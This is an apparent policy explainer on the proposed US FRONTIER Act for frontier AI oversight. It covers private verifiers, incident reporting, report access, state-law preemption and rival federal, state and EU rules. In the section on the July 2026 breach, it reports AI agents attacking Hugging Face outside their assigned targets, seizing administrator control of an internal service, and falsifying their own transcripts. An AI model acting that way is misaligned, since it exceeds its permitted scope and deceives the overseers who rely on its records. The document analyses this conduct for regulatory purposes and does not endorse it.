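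An IVO would approve the safeguards if it estimated the chance at one in 1,000, but not at one in 50. Today's tests can't reliably distinguish those two probabilities. A lab free to choose its IVO would have good reason to prefer one that gives lower estimates.

A lab also wouldn't have to follow its IVO's recommendations. It would have to describe what it had done or intended to do in response, and the IVO could call this inadequate, but the bill doesn't penalise the lab for leaving the problem in place. The government could intervene only if the risk became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, wants officials to have tools they can use earlier.

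People harmed in a disaster could sue the IVO that had approved the lab's safeguards only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Enron's investors, by contrast, could sue its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Some protection from lawsuits may be necessary, because few small organisations could afford to insure themselves against a catastrophe. An IVO could still lose its licence if safeguards it had verified turned out to be inadequate, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This exception might encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for officials to spot the serious ones.

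### Who would get the full reports

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the IVO's reports in full, and the US Attorney General could get them on request. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of a regular report. Labs could redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and anything that would reveal their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Since safeguards are risk-prevention mechanisms, a lab might use this last exception to hide much of what readers want to know. The lab would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any that seemed too broad.

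The bill is less clear about who would get the unredacted yearly compliance audits. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted copy, but another requires a lab that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Together they probably mean that the Under Secretary gets the full audit, while the Attorney General, who can sue the lab for violations, gets the redacted one. State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVO reports, but one clause seems to give them the original and another a redacted copy. These look like drafting errors that Congress could easily correct.

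No congressional committee would automatically receive a full audit or IVO report. Congress would get a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the Under Secretary would have to anonymise and aggregate the information. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. Neither report would identify a lab that had broken its own rules.

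### A breach like that of July 2026

If the bill had been fully in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face only if it was a "critical safety incident". The bill recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
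- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents stole a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. Deception is possible, because some agents falsified their own transcripts. But the bill exempts evaluations "designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI could point out that it was running a hacking test, but that defence would be weak because the test was designed to elicit attacks on assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI.

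"Loss of control" fits best, but the bill doesn't define it. OpenAI might argue that it could have switched off the agents' servers at any time. An official could reasonably answer that the company didn't know the attackers were its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If that happened on 20 July, when OpenAI staff linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the report was due on 23 July. But on 5 July staff had found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI had to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack began.

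| Recipient | What they would get | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary | A confidential report from OpenAI | 8 or 23 July 2026, depending on when the 72 hours began |
| State attorneys general who had opted in | The same report | None in the bill |
| OpenAI's IVO | Records and interviews on request | Promptly after each request |
| Hugging Face | Nothing | None |
| Public | A redacted copy of the next regular IVO report, which might cover the breach | 31 January 2027, if the previous report was dated 1 July |
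| Congress | Anonymised, aggregated information about the year's incidents | 1 January 2027, on the bill's yearly cycle |

The IVO might also decide that its earlier approval of OpenAI's safeguards no longer held. If it decided this on 27 July, the Under Secretary would have the IVO's supplementary report by 3 August and OpenAI's response by 24 August. OpenAI wouldn't have to publish either document, because the publication rule covers only the regular reports.

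The public learned of the breach in July, much sooner than the bill would have required. The bill would have made more difference in the Medicare case, which Australia knew nothing about. OpenAI would have had to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough evidence of a critical safety incident, instead of deciding for itself when to tell anyone. But it wouldn't have had to tell Australia, because the bill doesn't require companies to notify victims.

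A congressional committee might read in January that labs had reported four losses of control, but not be able to tell which labs or how serious the incidents were. It could then ask the Commerce Department for the original reports. Congress has its own authority to demand them, and exemptions from public-records law don't apply to it. But the bill restricts incident reports to personnel with a specific need to know, and an administration could cite that clause to withhold them.

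Committees would learn much more about an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to suspend a lab's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Four committees would get a copy of the order and the reasons for it within three days. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. But the July breach probably wouldn't have justified such an order, so Congress would have had to rely on the yearly report or its own requests.

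A lab that failed to report an incident could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Trahan's revision and the rival proposals

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would fix several of these weaknesses. The government would assign evaluators to labs, so labs could not pick lenient ones. Officials could issue corrective orders before a risk became imminent. Labs would also have to report near misses, so OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not disclosing the events of 5 July.

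The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her summary is not a bill, and the revision's effect on a case like OpenAI's will depend on how the final text defines a near miss.

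| Proposal | Supporters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | Introduced in July, then sent to committee |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Summary |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Outline |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Introduced in September 2025 |
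| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Introduced in November, then sent to committee |
| *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* | OpenAI | Company proposal |

Of the congressional proposals, the SAFE AI Act is at the earliest stage. The three members announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office released on the same day as Trahan's summary. Maloy's support could help the bill attract the Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

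A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already handle nuclear secrets, in charge of a federal testing programme for advanced AI models. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It would give government experts deeper access to the models than any tester has now, but the bill focuses much more on what a model can do than on whether staff follow their lab's procedures.

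Gottheimer and Lawler would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency access to a model, and information about its training and safety tests, before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review it and could take another 30. A lab would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Because the review is for models planned for release, it might never have covered the unreleased research model involved in the July breach.

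OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of the blueprint (Khan, 2026). OpenAI's knowledge could help Congress write workable rules, but the company also has a stake in how much inspectors can see and which state laws remain in force.

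### What is already law

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, although an earlier version did. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits.

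California's SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines them more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the July breach, unless the agents' deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the auditors. SB 813 began as a scheme for state-recognised verifiers that companies could choose to use, and AB 1405 as a register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Bills like these could increase the supply of qualified auditors, but a lab that doesn't want an audit can ignore a voluntary scheme.

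New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state legislature passed it shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published an early draft of their federal proposal. The audits are the closest state equivalent to the compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act, and Congress could learn from the first few if it let them go ahead.

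*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. These laws are easier for labs to accept but mostly require what labs were already doing, so their main benefit is that a lab can no longer quietly stop doing it.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents from a lab, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

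These powers go well beyond CAISI's because the Commission can use them without the lab's consent. They don't guarantee regular inspections, though, and the Commission has to decide which models to examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply with the EU rules. Under the code, they send the Commission a detailed report on each covered model and notify it of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A congressional committee could ask the labs for copies of what they have already sent the Commission.

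### The dispute over state laws

The hardest political question is preemption, or which state laws a federal law would displace. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The trade groups BSA and ITIC supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO opposed the preemption, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports.

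*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. The preemption clause in the July bill is narrower but has no expiry date. It covers only state requirements for outside audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws.

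The bill is also unclear about which existing laws it would displace. It bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If Congress means to displace those laws, it should name them in the bill, because a judge might give little weight to a sponsor's summary.

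ARI objects that state rules would disappear at once, while a market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines partly support this. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 December to set up an incident reporting system. Labs would have until July 2028 to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor. The IVO requirement would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If the department licensed that IVO in July 2028, the first IVO report might not arrive until about January 2030.

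For up to six months, labs might not have to report incidents to either the federal government or the states. The gap in compliance audits would be shorter than the gap in IVO assessments, since the federal audits could begin within months of the Illinois ones. Congress could avoid these gaps by keeping state rules in force until their federal replacements begin.

A lawsuit could create a longer gap. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a court might strike down the federal transparency rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, but leave the preemption clause standing. States could not then replace those rules. The post proposes adding one sentence to make preemption depend on the transparency rules remaining in force.

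The labs argue that federal law should preempt state AI laws because complying with many different ones wastes time and money. This is a fair complaint about duplicate reports, forms and definitions, but the industry's headline savings estimate is less persuasive. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by CCIA that preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers preemption of state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what displacing a few laws on audits and incident reports would save.

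Trahan's November version would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. This would prevent Congress from weakening the Illinois audits by accident. But courts might have to compare the laws clause by clause. For example, SB 53 gives labs longer to report an incident than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, while New York has the same limit but higher penalties for repeat violations. A lab might also still have to deal with several sets of auditors, the problem preemption was supposed to solve.

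### Private verifiers and the office that would oversee them

Fathom argues that competing private verifiers would improve their methods faster than Congress could update a law, and that the government could revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proved unreliable. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI also praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Both organisations know the subject well, but each promotes the kind of outside assessment that the bill would require.

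Competition among verifiers would help only if they competed to find more problems, which is unlikely while labs choose and pay them. Trahan's plan to have the government assign evaluators would make that kind of competition more plausible.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government assessors, because no private market for this work exists yet. The government could gradually transfer the work to approved private firms once there were enough good ones. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer makes a related argument for the NSA, saying private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about tests involving secret cyber or weapons information, but his argument is much weaker for audits of a lab's approval records.

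A public regulator would also need people and money, and the FRONTIER Act provides little of either. The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce will appoint them. The Senate wouldn't vote on the appointment, so senators couldn't question the nominee at a confirmation hearing. The bill sets no minimum staff or budget, and it doesn't mention CAISI. Labs would pay a fee to register, but it would cover only the cost of registration.

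This new office would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, covering safety frameworks, IVOs and changes to models. It would then have to license verifiers, review every incident report from a developer and judge disputes over redactions. Unlike the PCAOB, the office would have several jobs and little funding of its own, and it might approve weak verifiers to meet the deadlines.

Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle for the labs. An audit costing $5 million a year would be about 0.15% of the yearly AI spending of a company that just qualifies for the top tier. Lost time may be a bigger burden, especially if a lab's senior engineers have to answer questions from an IVO, a compliance auditor and several states in the same month.

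Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. His June executive order explicitly ruled out using its voluntary framework to create mandatory licensing for new models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could get a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement.
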